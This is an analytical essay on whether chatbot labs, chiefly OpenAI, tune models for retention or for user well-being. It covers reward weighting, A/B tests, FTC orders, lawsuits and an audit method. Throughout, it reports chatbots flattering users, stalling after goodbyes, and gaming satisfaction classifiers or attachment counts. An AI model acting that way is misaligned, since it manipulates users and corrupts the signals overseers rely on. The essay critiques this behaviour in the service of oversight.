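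Regret is a weak measure of healthy use. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel. Someone who ends a friendship on such advice may never regret it, because they still believe what the chatbot told them. Progress toward a goal has a similar flaw as a measure when the chatbot helped choose the goal. Answers to questions about sleep, work or time with friends would be harder for a persuasive chatbot to influence, but it would take more of these questions to cover what people use it for.

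Critics object that such measurement is too noisy to be useful. Anderson and colleagues reply that labs already optimize for proxies that affect people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. The statistics partly support them, at least for the largest products. The margin of error on a difference between two groups, in standard deviations, is

margin = 1.96 × √(2 / n)

where n is the number of replies in each group. Bringing the margin down to 0.03, about the size of the link between heavy use and later well-being on Character.AI, takes around 8,500 replies per group. If 5% of people reply, the lab has to ask 170,000 people per group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. But two candidate models probably differ much less than heavy and light users do. For an effect a tenth as large, the lab would need to ask 17 million people per group and wait weeks for each result. Follow-ups can therefore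 tell a lab whether a year of changes did harm more easily than they can help it choose next month's release.

Follow-ups raise harder privacy problems than OpenAI's existing counts. For Signals, OpenAI runs classifiers on messages without personal details, publishes only figures for large groups and adds random noise so that nobody can identify an individual. A lab that wants to learn from a person's regret has to keep a link between that person's reply and an old conversation, which may well be about something as private as their marriage. Anderson and colleagues want to collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers. But volunteers may be unusually reflective, and the strictest protections exclude important groups. Signals excludes users who give their age as under 18, and a measure of healthy use with the same rule would not cover teenagers.

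The objection about paternalism is that a company should not decide what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues respond that users could choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would have to explain why briefly, and the user could overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still influence people's choices. This answers the objection fairly well for those who choose the coach, but someone who spends hours every day with a chatbot because it agrees with them is unlikely to turn agreement off.

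Others argue that labs could leave training unchanged and rely on product features such as reminders. Anderson and colleagues think that a model trained for approval would keep undermining those features. For example, a user who presses "Keep chatting" on OpenAI's pop-up returns to a model that answers as it did before.

### Target, guardrail or correction

Labs can use a measure of task completion or well-being as the target they optimize, as a guardrail, or as a slow outcome that corrects a quick proxy. The measure faces a different amount of optimization pressure in each case.

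A measure used as a training target has to withstand millions of attempts that could exploit its weaknesses. The satisfaction classifier would fail quickly, because if a lab trained GPT-5 on labels from GPT-5, the model would learn to produce whatever GPT-5 mislabels as user satisfaction. A count of attached users would be just as fragile. A chatbot could lower it by changing the subject whenever users said they preferred it to people, and those users would stop saying so but might still feel that way. Checkable results hold up better. An agent rewarded only when the appointment appears in the clinic's calendar has fewer ways to cheat, so completion is a sensible target for agents, though not for conversation.

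Labs put less pressure on guardrail metrics, since they only check whether these got worse. Harm can still build up across releases. An A/B test with a million users per group can compare rates of emotional attachment only to within about 7%, so five updates that each raised attachment by 5% would probably all pass, for a total increase of 28%. A lab can catch this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed version from a year earlier. OpenAI's test cases make this comparison easy, because anyone can run an old and a new model on the same conversations.

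Using these measures as a correction has the longest record, because social media companies have tried it. In a 2021 blog post, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, then trains a model on their replies to predict everyone else's ratings. The survey is slow and covers few people, but the model can predict ratings for every video immediately.

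A chatbot company could correct thumbs-up ratings in the same way. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which follow-ups show how many people who liked a piece of relationship advice still think well of it a month later:

| | Thumbs-up per 100 answers | Share who still approve a month later | Lasting approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable answer | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Candid answer | 45 | 80% | 36 |

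Correcting the thumbs-up reward makes it favor the candid answer over the agreeable one. The lab can give the corrected reward without waiting a month for each user. But training on it will also favor answers that seem candid but still please people, so the 80% figure will gradually change. The lab has to keep surveying users of the new model and updating the figures.

A company that measures behavior in place of the outcome it wants can end up rewarding the wrong thing, as Facebook did. In January 2018 it announced that it would favor posts that led to meaningful interactions between people, and Mark Zuckerberg said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The ranking system couldn't measure whether an interaction was meaningful, so it gave points for comments, reshares and reactions. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found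 the change was rewarding outrage. A chatbot company that defined healthy use as a long, emotionally open conversation would risk the same mistake.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from people who had worked on such systems. Tom Cunningham later co-wrote OpenAI's usage paper. The 2024 paper concludes that surveys about individual items and measures of quality can raise retention above what ranking by engagement alone achieves. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that its interests and its users' are aligned, because it suggests that a company can ask people what they value without losing its audience. The paper also found that changes to ranking seldom affected well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. It reports that few people use the controls that platforms offer, which counts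 against relying on an optional well-being mode.

A company that adds surveys because they raise retention is still judging itself by retention. The surveys are a separate measure of success only if the company will also act on them when doing so loses users. OpenAI released HH despite its testers' doubts, which is a reason not to assume a company will do this.

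## What evidence would show which metric governs tuning?

A metric governs a decision if it determines the outcome when another metric supports a different choice. The most useful evidence about a lab is therefore a record of past cases in which its metrics conflicted and what it decided in each. For example, suppose an update raises 30-day retention but lowers the share of tasks that people finish. A company that cares only about retention would release it, and a company that cares only about finished tasks would not. If the update raised both metrics, either company would release it, so an observer couldn't tell from the release which metric governs.

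A list of the metrics a lab tracks is much weaker evidence. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it tested models for deception and for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but had "used [these tests] more to track overall progress" than to block a launch, so neither problem governed its releases. If OpenAI has since delayed a launch over either problem despite good A/B results, that would be good evidence that it kept its promise to block releases over a model's behavior.

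The best-documented conflict so far is the release of HH in April 2025, when OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval and whether they came back daily than to its testers' doubts. This one case isn't enough to establish a general rule, especially since OpenAI says it has changed its process.

### The records inside a lab

For the reward, an investigator would want a list of every component, its weight and the data used to train it. OpenAI has published the kinds of reward it uses but not their weights. Even the weights could mislead, because a component's influence also depends on how much its scores vary:

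influence ≈ weight × typical gap between its scores for two answers to the same message

Suppose a total score gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and thumbs ratings a weight of 0.1. If two answers typically differ by 0.2 points on helpfulness and 5 points on thumbs ratings, helpfulness moves the total by 0.18 and thumbs ratings move it by 0.5. Thumbs ratings therefore usually determine which answer scores higher, despite their smaller weight.

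Retention can also enter the reward without appearing on the list. A reward model trained on side-by-side choices learns which answers users prefer, and those may also be the answers that bring people back. If the correlation between the two is 0.3 (an invented figure) and training raises the average preference score by 2 standard deviations, the answers' tendency to bring people back rises by about 0.6 standard deviations, as long as the correlation holds. An engineer could then truthfully testify that no retention data went into the reward, even though training had increased retention. To measure the effect, the lab would have to train the model with and without the preference reward and compare how many users return to each version.

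A lab can investigate which metric governs tuning by looking at cases where the components of its reward conflict. It would take 10,000 training messages, have the model write two answers to each, and keep the pairs where thumbs ratings and helpfulness scores favor different answers. It would then count how often each component's preferred answer gets the higher total reward. This requires no new training, and the lab can publish the result without revealing how it weights the components.

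For training data, the important record is the rule for selecting conversations, along with samples of what it kept and discarded. A rule that looks neutral can still favor heavy users. Suppose one user in ten sends 20 messages a day and everyone else sends 2. In a random sample of messages, about 53% will come from the heavy users, though nobody decided to give them extra weight. A random sample of users would avoid this.

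An investigator would need a report on every release candidate, including those the lab rejected, with A/B results, staff objections and the name of whoever approved or vetoed it. OpenAI should have such records, since it promised in May 2025 to approve model behavior explicitly before each launch. But staff can write a report to justify a decision they have already made. A metric can also govern tuning without any conflict appearing in the reports, because engineers will stop submitting candidates that lower daily use if they know managers reject them. The investigator would therefore also need test plans written before the results came in, and a sample of the experiments that engineers dropped early.

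For team targets, the relevant records are written goals, performance reviews, and the criteria for bonuses and promotions. Turley's October 2025 memo contains a written goal, which would matter more if employees' pay depended on it, but whether it does is unknown. Bonus criteria can also reward a metric without naming it. A bonus for "successful launches" rewards retention if staff call a launch successful only when it raises retention in an A/B test. Employees who own shares also gain from a growing user count, whatever their bonuses depend on.

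### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can't see these records, but they could send the same messages to successive versions of a model and count flattering answers, needless follow-up questions and attempts to keep the user from leaving after a goodbye. If roughly one reply in eight to a goodbye contained such an attempt, testing 1,000 goodbyes per version would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the difference, small enough to clearly detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

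Researchers would need to collect the answers while each version is available, because labs withdraw old models. They should also test the consumer app, where memory and the system prompt can change the answers. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, which should help researchers match a change in behavior to a release.

Even a careful comparison can't identify the metric behind a change, because several objectives can produce the same habit:

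| Habit | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Thumbs-up ratings, return visits, or paid graders who like agreement |
| Ending answers with a question | Time spent, messages per user, or task completion if the question clarifies the request |
| Stalling after a goodbye | Time spent, messages per user, or imitation of emotional conversations in the training text |

Finding that a model flatters people identifies a real problem but is weak evidence of which metric the lab tuned it for. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to have tuned its model for time spent, return visits or approval. Suppose also that these objectives would produce a noticeably flattering model with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 80%, respectively. If the model turns out to flatter people, the probability that the lab tuned it for approval rises from 33% to 42%, while the probability that it tuned for time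 spent falls only to 26%.

A model's behavior is better evidence against an objective than for one. A model that answers a goodbye with a short goodbye and seldom asks unnecessary questions is unlikely to have been strongly optimized for minutes or messages. It could easily have been optimized for return visits, though, because people may prefer a chatbot that lets them leave. Outside testers can therefore check OpenAI's claim about time spent more easily than they can show whether daily use governs tuning.

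Researchers could run a sharper test by sending the same messages through ChatGPT accounts with and without ads, after making sure that both use the same model and settings. If the replies to accounts with ads contained many more follow-up questions, the model's general style couldn't explain the difference. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI could tune one model for everyone with ad revenue in mind.

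Researchers can also ask users to donate their chat logs, which show how real conversations develop and when people come back. Moore and colleagues compared their language model's labels with their own on 560 messages. Agreement was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human annotators and far above the 0.14 for OpenAI's satisfaction classifier. The team has published its labeling tool, so other researchers can apply it to new logs.

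In those logs, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Without logs from ordinary users, it is unclear how unusual that is. A better study would recruit a random panel of users before anyone knows who will come to harm, and collect their logs for a year. It could show whether people return sooner after flattering conversations, but not whether a lab noticed this and used it to choose a model.

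### What the FTC has asked

Regulators can demand records that outsiders lack. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened a study of chatbots that act as companions. The FTC said it wanted to know how companies evaluate the chatbots' safety and protect children. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Microsoft and Anthropic weren't on the list. The FTC can conduct such a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

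The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered requests, and a company official has to swear to the answers. Its definition of a companion product includes programs that can offer emotional support or educational and professional advice, so it is broad enough for a general assistant. Among other things, each company has to provide:

- daily and monthly active users for each month, and the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes spent, by age group;
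- its plans to make chat sessions more frequent or longer, including presentations to investors;
- any connection it has drawn between revenue and measures of engagement;
- research, including A/B tests, on what affects the frequency or length of sessions;
- the main metrics and thresholds it used to decide whether a version met its standards for release, and the job title of whoever approved it;
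- the safeguards it considered, and its reasons for rejecting any of them.

A company's reasons for rejecting safeguards could directly show conflicts between metrics. If it dropped a break reminder because the reminder reduced daily use, daily use governed that decision. Percentiles of daily use are also useful because they can show changes among heavy users that an average would hide. If the median stays at 5 minutes a day while the 95th percentile rises from 40 to 90, the people most at risk are spending much more time on the product.

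However, none of the order's requests mentions reward weights or bonus criteria, although companies must describe how they trained and fine-tuned their models. The questions about release metrics appear in a section on harmful effects, so a company might answer them with its safety tests and leave out the retention figures its managers saw at the same meeting.

The public may learn little even if the answers are complete. The FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form, and it must give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential. A public report might say that some companies compare retention before releasing a model, without naming the companies. The agency doesn't appear to have published a report from this study by December 2026. Its 2024 study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers did lead to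 a staff report, released in January 2025 (FTC, 2025).

The FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on September 30, 2026. This one could lead to legal action over unfair or deceptive practices. An unnamed source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said that it would probably look at AI systems that escape their developers' control, and that the agency planned to demand information and seek testimony from top executives. The FTC hasn't said whether it has found any violations, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

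Since the law covers deceptive claims, the FTC could in principle ask OpenAI for evidence behind its January 2026 statement that it doesn't optimize for time spent. There is no public sign that the FTC has done so.

### What plaintiffs allege

Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI claim that it put engagement before safety. Moore and colleagues mention seven that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed in November 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) followed on June 1, 2026. British Columbia sued in September and eight more US states sued on October 14, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Texas sued on October 23. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another private suit from November that also accuses OpenAI of prioritizing engagement.

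The plaintiffs don't all describe the same objective. Florida argues that OpenAI made ChatGPT act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximize engagement and subscription revenue, the Miami Herald reports. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man who nearly died, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to keep users talking." Arizona's attorney general alleges a design to "maximize compulsive use among minors" and a "trained tendency toward agreement," according to a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026). Texas claims that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

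These claims would need different evidence. A reward that favors user approval could support the claim about agreement, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI wanted longer conversations. A target for subscriber retention would support Florida's account of the company's motive, though staff could have pursued that target by making ChatGPT better at writing code. The plaintiffs can also cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became sycophantic, but this describes how the model behaved and doesn't show what the company was trying to achieve.

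All of these remain allegations, and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) points out that no court has established the eight states' claims. In the statement Newsroom America quotes, OpenAI defends its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and says no system can be perfect. The statement doesn't address the claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be engaging.

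The lawsuits may matter most for the evidence they bring out, since plaintiffs can make a company hand over internal messages and question its executives under oath. This has already happened in a copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that a filing made public in September 2026 quotes Turley, who is in charge of ChatGPT, as saying that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products. The filing concerns the use of news articles, not success metrics, but it shows that his candid remarks can reach the public.

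It also shows the limits of relying on lawsuits for evidence. Mother Jones' *AI exec* (2026) explains that only the lawyers may see the original documents. Mother Jones is one of the plaintiffs, so OpenAI's opponents chose the quotations that readers see. The case began in 2023, and these passages took almost three years to become public. At that pace, documents from the November 2025 lawsuits would appear in 2028, and a settlement could keep them private permanently. None of the suits seems to have produced a public document that shows which rewards OpenAI used or how A/B results decided a release.

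A verdict might not settle the question either. The states are suing mainly under consumer protection law, and a court could find that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety without deciding which metric governed its tuning.

### Companion-chatbot laws and share offerings

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That count is weak evidence of a company's priorities, because it can rise when more users are in crisis or when the company gets better at recognizing them. The law doesn't require companies to disclose how they choose or train a model. It does let people sue over violations,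 which could make more internal documents public.

A public company has to disclose more about how it is run, and it can be liable for false statements. In guidance issued in 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked companies to define the key metrics they report and explain how managers use them. US public companies also have to explain how they set their top executives' bonuses, although they can withhold specific targets if disclosure would help competitors. These disclosures could provide good evidence about team targets, but they are less likely to reveal anything about rewards or training data.

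The figures in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus are mostly about spending. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Anthropic expects customers who pay by usage to provide most of its revenue for the foreseeable future. These figures make it plausible that Anthropic's managers care more about business customers than about how often consumers open Claude, but they don't show how the company chooses between versions of Claude.

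OpenAI's prospectus would be more informative, because OpenAI announces ChatGPT's weekly users more regularly than any other figure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public in 2027. If the prospectus lists weekly users as a key metric, OpenAI should have to explain how managers use the number.

### An audit of one year's releases

An independent reviewer could answer the question more directly by examining every release decision a lab made in one year. The reviewer would start with a list of all release candidates, including those the lab rejected, delayed or withdrew, and check it against technical logs for omissions.

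Before seeing any results, the reviewer would choose two measures. One would be retention, for example the share of users who come back within seven days. The other would be a measure of well-being or task completion, such as the rate of conversations with signs of emotional dependence. For each decision, the reviewer would compare the candidate with the model it was meant to replace. The conflicts are the decisions in which both measures changed by more than the margin of error and pointed opposite ways. Here is how 40 decisions might turn out, with invented numbers:

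| Result for the candidate | Released | Not released |
|---|---|---|
| Better on both measures | 14 | 2 |
| Better retention, worse well-being | 7 | 1 |
| Worse retention, better well-being | 1 | 3 |
| Worse on both measures | 0 | 6 |
| No clear difference on at least one | 4 | 2 |

Only 12 of the 40 decisions are conflicts. In 10 of them, the lab chose the option with better retention, releasing seven candidates that improved it and rejecting three that reduced it. If the lab were equally likely to favor either measure, it would favor retention in 10 or more of the 12 conflicts only about 2% of the time. With only four conflicts, it would favor retention in all four by chance about 6% of the time, so a lab with few releases would need more than one year of data.

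The size of each change matters too. A lab might reasonably accept a tiny loss of retention for a large gain in well-being, or the reverse. If it releases a candidate whenever

a × change in retention + b × change in well-being > 0

then past conflicts put limits on b/a, the importance it gives to well-being relative to retention. Suppose both changes use standardized units. If the lab released a candidate that gained 0.5 on retention and lost 0.2 on well-being, b/a must be below 2.5. If it rejected one that gained 0.3 and lost 0.4, b/a must be above 0.75. A few more conflicts would narrow the range.

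Retention may seem to govern tuning when something else does. If better coding brings people back, a lab that chooses models for their coding will usually also choose those with higher retention. A reviewer can test for this by reading the reasons staff gave at the time and checking whether the lab still favored higher retention among candidates that were equally good at coding.

The row of unclear results is just as important because an A/B test can detect small changes in retention more easily than small changes in a rare harm. Many real conflicts will therefore look like a clear gain in retention and no clear change in well-being. A lab that releases all of those candidates is letting retention govern, even if it intends to put well-being first. Comparing the year's first and last models on well-being would show whether small losses had added up.

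Labs could also avoid recording conflicts by not measuring well-being at all, so the reviewer should publish the share of releases that had no such measure.

Some of the arrangements for an audit may soon exist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will bring in embedded outside evaluators, who could carry out this audit if Anthropic gave them access to its product decisions. *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (IBTimes UK) reports that Texas wants a court-approved independent evaluator to approve each OpenAI model before its release in the state. That evaluator would check whether each model is safe, but would also need access to the candidates OpenAI didn't release to find out which metric governs tuning.

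The reviewer can examine release records without exposing trade secrets. Companies will object that a rival who knew which changes raised retention could copy them without paying for the experiments. To prevent this, the reviewer can read the records on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors do, and publish only the number of conflicts, which measure prevailed, and the size of the changes in broad bands. A finding such as "retention prevailed in 10 of 12 conflicts" could embarrass the company, but a rival couldn't learn how to build anything from it.

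Privacy is a harder problem, because a measure of emotional dependence comes from some of the most intimate conversations people have with a chatbot. For the count, the reviewer needs only totals for each test group, and can leave out groups so small that someone might recognize a person in them. Checking that the lab's classifier measures dependence correctly requires reading some conversations. These could come from users who agree to share them for this purpose, with names and other identifying details removed, although these users may differ from those who decline.
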